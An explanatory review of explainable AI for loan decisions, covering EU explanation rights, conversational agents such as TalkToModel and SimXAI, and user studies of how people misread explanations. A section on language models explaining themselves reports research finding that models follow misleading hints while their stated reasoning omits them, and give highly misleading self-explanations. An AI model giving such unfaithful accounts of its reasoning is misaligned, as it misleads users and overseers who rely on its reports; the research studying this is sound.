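DoX would be a poor test of compliance with the ruling. A lender could multiply its score by attaching fifty pages about credit reports and still not tell the applicant how it had used her data. The extra pages would make the explanation less concise, and a score that doesn't measure truth can't establish which procedure the lender applied. The ruling also weakens the argument that the law concerns only what information is present. It doesn't require proof that the customer understood, but a text that an ordinary person can't follow doesn't comply, however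 complete it is. The guidelines on ranking similarly call for platforms to consider the needs and technical abilities of average users.

Two other laws give related rights:

| Law | What the explanation must answer | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | What role did the AI system play in the decision, and what were the main elements of the decision? | From 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
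| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | How did the lender assess my creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing? | From 20 November 2026 |

Article 86 covers decisions that a company or public body bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose file went to a loan officer along with the network's prediction. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

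In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would leave the date for Article 86 unchanged but postpone the provision that determines which systems are high-risk. If the delay took effect, it is doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before the classification rules apply.

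The Consumer Credit Directive is more specific about loans. It also lets consumers give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision. But it excludes credit secured on a home, so even in the EU it would not cover the home equity line Mary applied for.

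## Conversational agents that route questions to explanation methods: TalkToModel and SimXAI

Mary might ask what the network would decide if her last inquiry were a year old. To answer her, someone has to change that value in her record and run the network again, because no document about credit reports contains the answer. A conversational agent can do this. It works out what kind of question the user has, runs a method that can answer it, and puts the result into words.

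### TalkToModel: turning a question into a command

In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2022; journal version 2023), Slack, Krishna and colleagues describe an agent that works with any classifier for tabular data. The agent is built around a small formal language with 24 operations, such as selecting a group of cases, changing a value, making a prediction and finding a counterfactual.

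In one of their examples, a user asks about patients over 30 and wants to know what would happen to the predictions if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

1. A parser translates the question into a command that selects patients over 30, adds 10 to their BMI and makes new predictions.
2. The program runs the command. The classifier now predicts diabetes for 69.9 per cent of the group, up from 53.2 per cent.
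3. The program inserts these figures into a prepared sentence.

The parser is T5, a language model that Slack and colleagues trained further on questions paired with commands. For each new dataset, their software generates 20,000 to 40,000 of these pairs by inserting the dataset's feature names and values into prepared questions. As the parser writes a command, the program blocks any word that would break the rules of the formal language. Every command therefore runs, but it may not be the one the user wanted. On test questions from three datasets, the best parser produced exactly the right command 63.5 to 76.8 per cent of the time. When a question needed a combination of operations absent from the training data, the figure fell to between 24 and 51 per cent.

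When a user asks which features are important, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME. As a rough check of how faithful each explanation is to the classifier, it slightly alters the features that the explanation ranks highest. It then reports the explanation whose top features change the prediction most when altered.

Slack and colleagues took 31 core questions from the XAI Question Bank and found that their formal language could express 30 of them. A suitable command therefore exists for each of those 30 questions, but the parser may not find it, and the answer may not satisfy the user.

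A user study compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each was asked five questions about a diabetes classifier with each tool. With TalkToModel, the healthcare workers answered 86 per cent of the questions and got 92 per cent of those answers right. With the dashboard, they answered 75 per cent and got 66 per cent of those right. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard.

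Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about which features mattered most for one patient. To answer them, users had to find the right tab, select the patient and sort the features. Much of TalkToModel's advantage therefore came from not requiring users to know where to find the answer.

### XAgent: the question bank as software

Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022), in *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, based an agent, later named XAgent, directly on the XAI Question Bank. They split entries such as "How accurate/precise/reliable are the predictions?" into separate questions, which brought the total to 73. They then used the language model GPT-3 to generate 310 paraphrases, and seven people with a background in machine learning rated how close each one was to the original.

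XAgent compares a user's question with this collection and picks the closest of the 73 questions. It then runs whatever the designers assigned to that question and fills in a template. For example, it runs SHAP for a "why" question and a counterfactual method for a "why not" question about tabular data.

Only 23 of the 73 questions needed an explanation method. The answers to the other 50 could come from documents about the data or model, from running the model on a changed case, or from outside sources. For "How does the system make predictions?", one of the most basic questions in the bank, Nguyen and his co-authors found no method that met their criteria. These included public code and support for several types of model and data.

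In tests on reworded questions, XAgent picked the right entry 72 per cent of the time overall and 85 per cent of the time for the 23 questions that needed an explanation method. The researchers left user testing for future work.

### Why follow-up questions caused trouble

XAgent's designers assumed that each question would contain everything needed to answer it, so they left out the component that normally keeps track of a conversation. MYCIN had the same limitation in the 1970s. In one published example, XAgent tells a user that they will not get a loan, the user asks "Why?", and XAgent replies that it isn't sure it understood.

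*XAgent*, by Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, describes a later version that asks for missing details, such as which feature a user means by "this feature". When it can't match a question, it offers the five closest ones from the bank. It also uses the language model Llama 2 to make the templates sound more natural and to define terms. It would now answer "What is a credit inquiry?", but from Llama 2's training rather than from a checked document. The designers knew that Llama 2 could produce false information, but they preferred an inaccurate definition to none.

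TalkToModel did keep track of context. Two of its operations retrieve the last group of cases and the last action, so it can interpret "What do you predict for them?" In the study by Slack and colleagues, this part of the system failed on only six of more than 1,000 messages.

TalkToModel could still misinterpret other follow-ups. In a later example, a user asks what the classifier would predict if a patient's glucose were 50, and TalkToModel replies that diabetes is unlikely. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel leaves glucose at 50, sets BMI to 105 and replies that diabetes is likely. The reply includes both values, so an attentive user could notice the mistake, but someone who read only the prediction would draw the wrong conclusion about glucose.

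People can refer back to almost anything in a conversation, such as a feature, a number or an earlier answer. A system that relies on rules and prepared examples can handle only the kinds of reference its designers thought of.

### SimXAI: eleven functions and one language model

In *SIMXAI* (October 2026), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the parser, the conversation rules and the templates with a single language model that can call functions. They used a model with eight billion parameters, small by current standards, and did not train it further. Developers give the model a written description of each function, including what it does, what information it needs and what it returns.

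There are 11 functions, which Nguyen and colleagues derived from the XAI Question Bank. Nine correspond closely to the bank's nine categories:

| Category | What the function returns |
|---|---|
| Input | Information about the training and test data |
| Output | What the model's outputs mean |
| Performance | A measure of how well the model performs |
| How | An explanation of the model's overall behaviour |
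| Why | The reasons for one prediction |
| Why not | The reasons the model did not give an expected result |
| What if | The prediction for a changed case |
| How to be that | Changes that would produce a chosen result |
| How to still be this | Changes that would leave the result the same |

The other two return the prediction for a case and a general description of the model. SimXAI doesn't include the explanation methods, so Mary's lender would have to connect methods such as CEM and SHAP.

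The question about glucose shows how SimXAI works. Nguyen and colleagues print the user's messages and the replies, and their algorithm indicates what happens in between:

1. **Decide whether to call a function.** Here the language model has to, because only the classifier can supply the prediction. For some other questions it answers from its own training.
2. **Choose the function.** "What if it was 105?" calls for a prediction on a changed case.
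3. **Fill in the arguments.** An argument is a piece of information that the function needs. The message supplies the number 105 but doesn't name the feature.
4. **Look for what is missing.** The previous question was about glucose, so "it" means glucose. If the user had opened the conversation with this question, the search would have found nothing, and SimXAI would have asked which feature to change.
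5. **Run the function.** The classifier makes a prediction for the same patient with glucose at 105.
6. **Word the answer.** SimXAI replies that with glucose at 105 the patient is still likely to have no diabetes.

A developer can add a function by writing it and describing it, without preparing thousands of example questions.

### Choosing the right function and reporting its result

Nguyen and colleagues tested how often SimXAI chose the right function, using single questions and conversations of different lengths:

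| Test | Requests | Right function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Long conversations about a text classifier | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about a heart-rate model | 31 | 96% |

They suggest that accuracy rose in longer conversations because the context helped the model understand what users wanted. But the tests differed in other ways too. GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations, in some cases after being given the list of 11 functions, so its questions may have fitted the functions unusually well. The test sets are also small, and the 96 per cent accuracy probably reflects a single mistake.

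These figures count a request as correct if the function matches, even if its arguments are wrong. TalkToModel's mistake with BMI could therefore have counted as a success, because the system made a prediction for a changed case. A separate test covered this kind of error by checking whether answers that depended on earlier messages used them sensibly. About 91 per cent of these answers did so in the conversations about the text classifier, and 95 per cent in those about heart rate.

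A language model that words the answers may alter the results it reports, a risk that templates largely avoid. To measure this, the researchers wrote out the correct function output for 71 questions and judged whether SimXAI's replies preserved it without adding unsupported claims. The replies passed 93.6 per cent of the time for the text classifier and 91.5 per cent for heart rate. A failure rate of 6 to 9 per cent could matter a good deal to Mary if, for example, the agent told her to wait two years instead of two months.

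### Thirty people try both agents

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the conversational part of TalkToModel with SimXAI and left its classifier and explanation methods unchanged. Thirty people without specialist knowledge, recruited online, used both versions in random order. With each version, they had nine multiple-choice questions to answer about the diabetes data and classifier, such as which feature was most important for a patient's prediction.

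| Measure | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Messages per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

Twenty-four of the 30 participants preferred the version with SimXAI and five preferred the original. Everyone used both versions, so differences between people can't explain the result, and the gap in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance.

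TalkToModel's 59 per cent is much lower than the 92 per cent that healthcare workers achieved with it in the earlier study. The new study used different participants and questions, including some designed to require follow-ups, which TalkToModel was known to handle poorly. These questions fairly test whether SimXAI fixes that weakness, but they probably make the improvement larger than it would be on standalone questions.

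The title of the paper refers to increased "understanding", but, as in the YAI4Hu quizzes, participants could look up the answers as they went.

### Faithful to the tool, but is the tool right?

The right answers in these tests were whatever the explanation methods returned. If SHAP ranked glucose as the most important feature, a participant who chose glucose was marked correct, even if SHAP was wrong about the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not test whether the methods were faithful to the model, and that an accurate report of a tool's output can still mislead.

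Even if SimXAI worked perfectly, it would repeat word for word CEM's impossible proposal that an applicant have more satisfactory accounts than total accounts. TalkToModel at least compares several explanations of feature importance before choosing one, while SimXAI leaves that comparison to the system it is attached to.

The faithfulness test is also of little use for questions that SimXAI answers without calling a function. If the bank's system had no function for defining credit terms, the language model would probably answer "What is a credit inquiry?" from memory, and there would be no function output to compare with the reply.

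SimXAI doesn't anticipate implicit questions either. Its loop begins when a user sends a message and ends with a reply to it. If Mary never asks whether checking her own credit report counts as an inquiry, nothing in the algorithm leads SimXAI to tell her. The language model might add the information by chance, but the evaluation did not measure whether it does.

An agent could take more initiative by guessing what users need and suggesting what to ask next. *ConvXAI* (2023), which describes an earlier system that helped people with scientific writing, recommends this and made it a design requirement. The system's designers had found that users valued having several kinds of explanation but often felt overwhelmed by a list of them. Sovrano and Vitali's archetypes could be one source of suggested questions.

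### Do people make better decisions?

The right information from an agent is useful only if people can act on it. A loan officer, for example, needs to know when to ignore an AI system's recommendation. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw the system's recommendation and could change their decision. The system was right 70 per cent of the time, so each person would have seen about three wrong recommendations.

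One group received only the recommendation. The other four could also use five explanation methods, which the researchers had matched to categories in the XAI Question Bank. Each of these four groups had a different interface: a dashboard, a chat with buttons, a similar chat that steered participants towards the features behind their own first decision, and an agent that used GPT-4 to interpret typed questions and word the answers. The agent has much the same design as SimXAI.

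| Group | Correct final decisions | Switched when the system was right | Kept their own answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat about their own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 agent | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. All four groups with explanations were significantly more likely than the first group to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. People with the GPT-4 agent also did this significantly more often than those with the dashboard. Some people with explanations were more willing to accept good advice, which roughly offset the losses, and the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

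The detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard. The groups did not differ significantly in how well people thought they understood the system. He and colleagues also measured understanding more objectively, by comparing the three features that people considered most important with SHAP's ranking. The GPT-4 group did worst, significantly below the other three groups with explanations. On one of three measures of trust, people with explanations rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people without them did, but a chat was not significantly better than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that conversational explanations improve understanding.

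He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. A fluent answer may make a recommendation seem well founded whether or not it is. They did not test this directly, and they added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan. Still, the result is a reason for caution about SimXAI, whose users also rated its answers as clearer and more accurate. An agent can be very good at retrieving explanations and still make people too ready to agree with the system it explains. The two studies don't conflict, because SimXAI's users were not given any wrong recommendations.

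### When a language model explains itself

In SimXAI, a language model answers questions about a separate classifier. If Mary asks why the classifier refused her, a developer can compare the agent's reply with SHAP's output, and test SHAP's output against the classifier. If she asks the agent, "Why did you say that?", she is asking about the language model, which none of the 11 functions covers. The model can only write another answer, and there is no tool output to check it against. The same is true when someone asks a general chatbot to justify its advice.

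Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic first uses a simple score:

*s* = 1 (abnormal heart tracing) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear non-cardiac cause)

A patient with a score of 2 or more goes to the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, and a raised result for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, brings the total to 2.5. Without the raised troponin result, the score would stay at 1.5 and the patient would not be sent to the specialist.

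The clinic then adds a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture. The answer sounds sensible but gives the doctor nothing to check. Pafla and colleagues invented the exchange, so it doesn't show how often real chatbots answer this way.

Researchers have measured the problem by adding misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a professor favours a particular answer. If a model follows the hint, an honest account of its answer should mention it. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that hints can shift a model's answers even when its written reasoning never mentions them. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before answering had followed a misleading hint. The answer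 did not acknowledge the hint in more than half of the cases, and neither the answer nor the reasoning did in 11.8 per cent.

Reasoning that leaves out the hint can still be partly true. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model reaches the hinted answer by reinterpreting "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. The reasoning shows this faulty step but not what prompted it. For a user who wants to know why the model went wrong, the hint would be more useful than the faulty step.

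Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a different test. If a model's explanation of one answer is faithful, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They collected explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on subjects such as heart disease and income. Five other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The score is

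(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent, for example, they would remove a fifth of the errors and score 20 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations contained information about how they behaved. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also improved human participants' predictions, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had constructed the similar cases.

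Any plausible explanation would provide some of this benefit. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Models' explanations of their own answers therefore seem to draw on some information that outsiders lack, but most of what they convey is available to an outsider who sees the same question and answer.

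Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

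Larger models may explain themselves better, but only up to a point. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten older open-weight models to classify a text, edit it to change their own classification, and then classify the edited version. The edits worked about 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify its reasons first made its edits look more like the ones people would choose, but they worked less often. Mayne and colleagues found a similar benefit from size among small models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

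A user can try a version of this test by asking a chatbot what would change its advice, making that change in a new conversation and seeing whether the advice changes. One attempt isn't enough, because a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises this problem about existing tests of faithfulness. If the advice changes reliably, the user has learned how the chatbot responds to that change, but not necessarily why it gave the original advice.

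## What people wrongly read into a single explanation: the Explanation Navigator study

An agent can answer every question correctly and still leave its user with a false belief from an earlier explanation. Mary's page lists the recent inquiry as the most important thing to improve first. She could easily conclude that the inquiry was the main reason she was refused, but CEM doesn't measure that. If she thinks she already knows the main reason, she has no reason to ask about it.

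Yueqing Xuan, Kacper Sokol and Danula Hettiachchi studied how people make such mistakes, and how to correct them, in *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026).

### Four questions about one refused applicant

The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. The interviews were about a neural network that uses six features from the HELOC data to score requests for a higher credit limit. Applicants need a score of 50, and one called Alex had scored 31.

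Participants saw three explanations of that score, one at a time:

- a feature attribution, computed with SHAP;
- a counterfactual explanation, which listed the smallest changes that would lead to a different result;
- a set of curves, each showing how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

The interviewer asked the same four questions about each explanation and told participants to use only the information in front of them. No explanation answers all four. The table shows which questions each explanation answers and, for the rest, how many of the nine participants read an answer into it.

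| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | Answers it | 7 people | 9 people |
| Did this feature's present value help or hurt? | Answers it | 4 people | 6 people |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 people | 1 person | Answers it |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | 3 people | Answers it | Answers it |

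Participants generally did well when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and instead worked out an answer from their own assumptions about how the explanation worked.

Some participants thought a negative contribution meant that the feature's value should be raised. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. But one of the six features is the percentage of available credit an applicant has already used. If a high percentage lowered the score, using more credit would probably lower it further.

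Seven of the nine participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most. A search for the smallest changes can leave out a feature that counted more against Alex, because changing the outcome through that feature would take a larger change. All nine participants also ranked features by the shape of their curves, for example by picking the steepest. A steep curve means that the score is sensitive to a feature, but if Alex's value is close to average, that feature may have done little to set his score apart from anyone else's. All nine also expected Alex's curves to hold for other applicants.

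The researchers count the curves as answering the last question. That seems generous, because participants added up the effects they read from separate curves, and in a neural network the effect of one change can depend on another. A later online study avoided the problem by asking about a single feature.

### Leaky explanations

The researchers call these *leaky explanations*, after the software development term "leaky abstraction". A leaky abstraction hides technical details that its user sometimes needs. For example, a program may let someone open a file on another computer as if it were on her own, but when the connection fails, she has to know where the file is. Similarly, an explanation leaves out how it was produced, which a reader may need to know to judge what they can conclude from it.

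Whether an explanation leaks depends on the question. Alex's curves work well for showing what would happen if he paid more bills on time, but they leak when someone uses them to find out what hurt his score most.

Nine interviews is a small sample, and an interviewer who asks a question implies that it has an answer. But *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar pattern among 200 people who judged statements about medical risk models. These models were simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations could not have caused the mistakes. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left open.

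When a statement was about what the explanation showed, 85 per cent of participants were right with a picture of how two features affected the result, 68 per cent with a ranking of features, 53 per cent with a counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. When it was about what the explanation left open, participants did best with the counterfactual, but only 39 per cent were right. So people also easily read too much into the two explanations they read most accurately. Participants who did well on statements about what an explanation showed were no better at judging what it left open. With the ranking of features, those who misjudged what it left open were more confident than those who got it right.

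### More explanations did not reliably help

In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations of Alex's score on one dashboard, which together answered all four questions. Even with this information, many people kept relying on the explanation they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the feature attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that curves can rank features. Another ignored the attribution because its increases and decreases made no sense to them.

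In the third stage, participants questioned a chatbot that picked a suitable explanation method for each question, much as SimXAI does. Some misunderstandings remained after this stage too. One person read a feature attribution and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another compared the attribution for Alex with a ranking for the whole network and was confused by the difference. The chatbot gave both of them relevant information but didn't tell them what was wrong with their earlier reading.

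The published results describe individual cases and do not give the number of people who corrected themselves, so they show that extra explanations can fail to remove an error but not how often this happens.

### Pointing out the gap, then filling it

Research on misconceptions suggests why. People often keep a false belief after reading the correct information. They are more likely to change their minds if a text identifies the false belief, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. The researchers designed their own chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, on this principle. It keeps the original explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

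1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that. For this it uses notes, written by the developers, on what each method is for, how it works and what it cannot show.
3. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the user why.
4. It then presents an explanation that can, and says why this one is suitable.

If someone looking at a curve asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve comes from varying one feature while the rest stay fixed, so it doesn't measure how much that feature contributed to the current score. The chatbot then shows a feature attribution instead. It would have used the curve if it could have answered the question from it.

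The Navigator uses GPT-5.1 for the conversation and, like SimXAI, runs the explanation methods in ordinary code. The chatbot mentions only the limitation that affects the user's question, because with a full list the user would have to work out which limitations mattered.

### The test with 316 people

Half the participants in the online study saw feature attributions, and the other half saw curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first group had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second also had a chatbot that carried out the first three steps, so it pointed out limits without filling the gap. The third had the full Navigator.

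Participants first studied two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. The researchers then took the chatbots away and asked participants ten questions about two new applicants. Participants could answer four of the questions from the explanation on the screen. The correct answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". This tests understanding better than the YAI4Hu and SimXAI quizzes did, because participants could not look up the answers in the tool.

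The table gives the percentage of correct responses to those six questions:

| Explanation | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

All the differences within each row are statistically significant. Random guessing would have got about 28 per cent of the attribution questions right, so people who had only the attribution did no better than chance, even though they could choose "cannot tell".

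Participants did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. They would have done worse if they had simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. For feature attribution, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6 per cent with the explanation alone to 79.2 per cent with the limited chatbot and 80.4 per cent with the full Navigator. For curves, the full Navigator added 13.4 percentage points. It had no significant advantage over the limited chatbot on these questions, as expected, since both handled them in the same way.

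Neither chatbot made the explanations seem significantly easier to understand. People who learned only about the limits of a feature attribution rated it less detailed than the other two groups did, though there was no such difference for curves. Participants found the full Navigator more useful than the limited version.

No group in the study had a chatbot that supplied a suitable explanation without pointing out the limits of the first one, so the case against SimXAI's approach rests on the nine interviews. The study also didn't test what people believed before they used the chatbot, so the chatbot may have prevented misunderstandings more than it corrected them.

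The chatbot groups had other advantages over the group with no chatbot. They were instructed to find out what the explanation could not show, and they spent about five or six minutes longer on the study. These differences don't explain why the full Navigator beat the limited version, since both of those groups had the same instructions and took about the same time. The test also covered mistakes from the interviews that the developers' notes already addressed, so the Navigator may do less well with mistakes nobody foresaw.

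The benefit would probably be smaller in everyday use. Participants had to ask at least ten questions and asked only 11 or 12 on average, so without that requirement people might ask none. In a sample of 100 questions, the full Navigator chose the right method for 83. Even in the study, its users wrongly thought they could answer more than a third of the questions that the explanation didn't answer.

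### A six-part text for every graphic

The Navigator waits for a question. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested a text that doesn't. In this study, GPT-5.6 Sol received an explanation graphic with some background on the model, and wrote a text in six fixed parts:

- what the AI system is for;
- what kind of graphic this is;
- how to read it;
- what it shows in this case;
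- an example or analogy;
- what it means in practice.

The text therefore answers the same implicit questions for every reader. The 128 participants rated seven graphics, including SHAP charts and heatmaps, with and without the text. On a five-point scale, their perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding improved for all seven graphics, and most among people who rarely used XAI tools. The gain did not differ significantly between local and global explanations.

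However, nobody tested what participants had understood. They only rated their agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works". Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and their timing data make this more plausible. The text for a heatmap of a circuit board has about 200 words, which would take most people nearly a minute to read. Half the participants spent less than 15 seconds on that page, including the time to give their ratings. Yet this graphic had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, so many people apparently felt better informed by a text they could not have read in full.

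According to the same text, such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent in an earlier study. That figure could increase a reader's trust in the system without improving their understanding of the heatmap.

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, measured both perception and understanding. They showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants, first without an explanation and then with one of three kinds. All three raised the managers' ratings of the dashboard, which covered things like clarity and trustworthiness. The managers also judged five factual statements about each version, and here the results were quite different:

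| Added explanation | Change in the number of correct answers, out of five |
|---|---|
| The model's ranking criteria | Fell by about half a point at every level of AI knowledge |
| Counterfactuals | Fell from 2.93 to 2.36 for managers with the least AI knowledge, no significant change for the rest |
| Important features | Rose from 1.98 to 3.35 for managers with the most AI knowledge, no significant change for the rest |

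The managers rated their own knowledge of AI. The one improvement may be partly luck, because that group's starting score was unusually low. The plain dashboard always came first, so tiredness could also explain some of the declines. For some statements the right answer was "you can't tell", and it isn't clear whether the ranking criteria overwhelmed the managers or led them to conclude too much. Either way, their higher ratings weren't a sign that they understood the dashboard better.

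### When a single explanation is enough

These results also support giving people one short explanation when it matches their question. All nine people interviewed could tell from the counterfactual what Alex would have to change. If Mary only wants to know what to change, her three targets are enough, and a conversation would only take up her time.

American lenders already give rejected applicants short lists of reasons. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a lender that refuses an application must state its reasons under the Act. If it used a credit score, it must also name the key factors that lowered the score. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but warns that more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A BankersOnline discussion, *aan how many denial reasons*,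 quotes this passage and points out that it doesn't forbid a fifth reason.

A single output is also easier to check. Anyone with access to the network can change Mary's three values, run it again and see whether it approves her. A regulator can look at the page she saw. With a chatbot, the regulator would need a record of the whole conversation, and the next applicant might receive a different answer to the same question.

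Conversation also takes time. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, people who saw only the system's recommendation took 22 minutes on average. Those with a dashboard of explanations took 34 minutes, and those with the GPT-4 agent took 62, though they probably spent part of that time waiting for replies.

A short list can still mislead if people think it answers a different question. If Mary's lender copied CEM's three factors into its notice as the main reasons for refusing her, it would be making the same mistake as the seven people who thought the features in Alex's counterfactual were the most important ones.

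### Choosing which unasked questions to answer

Few people would think to ask the implicit question "What can't I conclude from this?" The Navigator addresses it only after the user asks something else, so it can't help someone who misreads an explanation and closes the page without asking anything. Sovrano and Vitali's archetypes don't help much either. Applied to the terms on Mary's page, they produce "What is an inquiry?" but not "Does 'most important' mean that it hurt my score the most?"

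Designers could find such questions by interviewing a few people, as Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi did, and answer the most common ones beside the explanation. Mary's page might say, "These changes would have led to approval. They are not necessarily the main reasons we refused you." Nobody has tested a note like this. The results for the limited chatbot suggest that the note would help some readers, and would help more if it came with the actual reasons.

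A page can usefully add only so much explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes an interviewee who describes AI explanations as "complete information overload", and it recommends showing the essentials first and the details in layers. YAI4Hu's cards follow this pattern, but users still found them more cumbersome than the plain page. The full Navigator gave people more to read than the limited version and still produced better results, probably because the extra explanation answered something they had just asked. A system that answers unasked questions has to guess what will be useful, and each wrong guess gives the reader more text to read.

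It therefore makes sense to put an answer on the page itself only if, without it, a reader would be likely to draw a false conclusion or act against her interests. Mary's page would include the note about reasons and a sentence saying that checking her own credit report does no harm. A general account of how credit scores work could stay behind a link.
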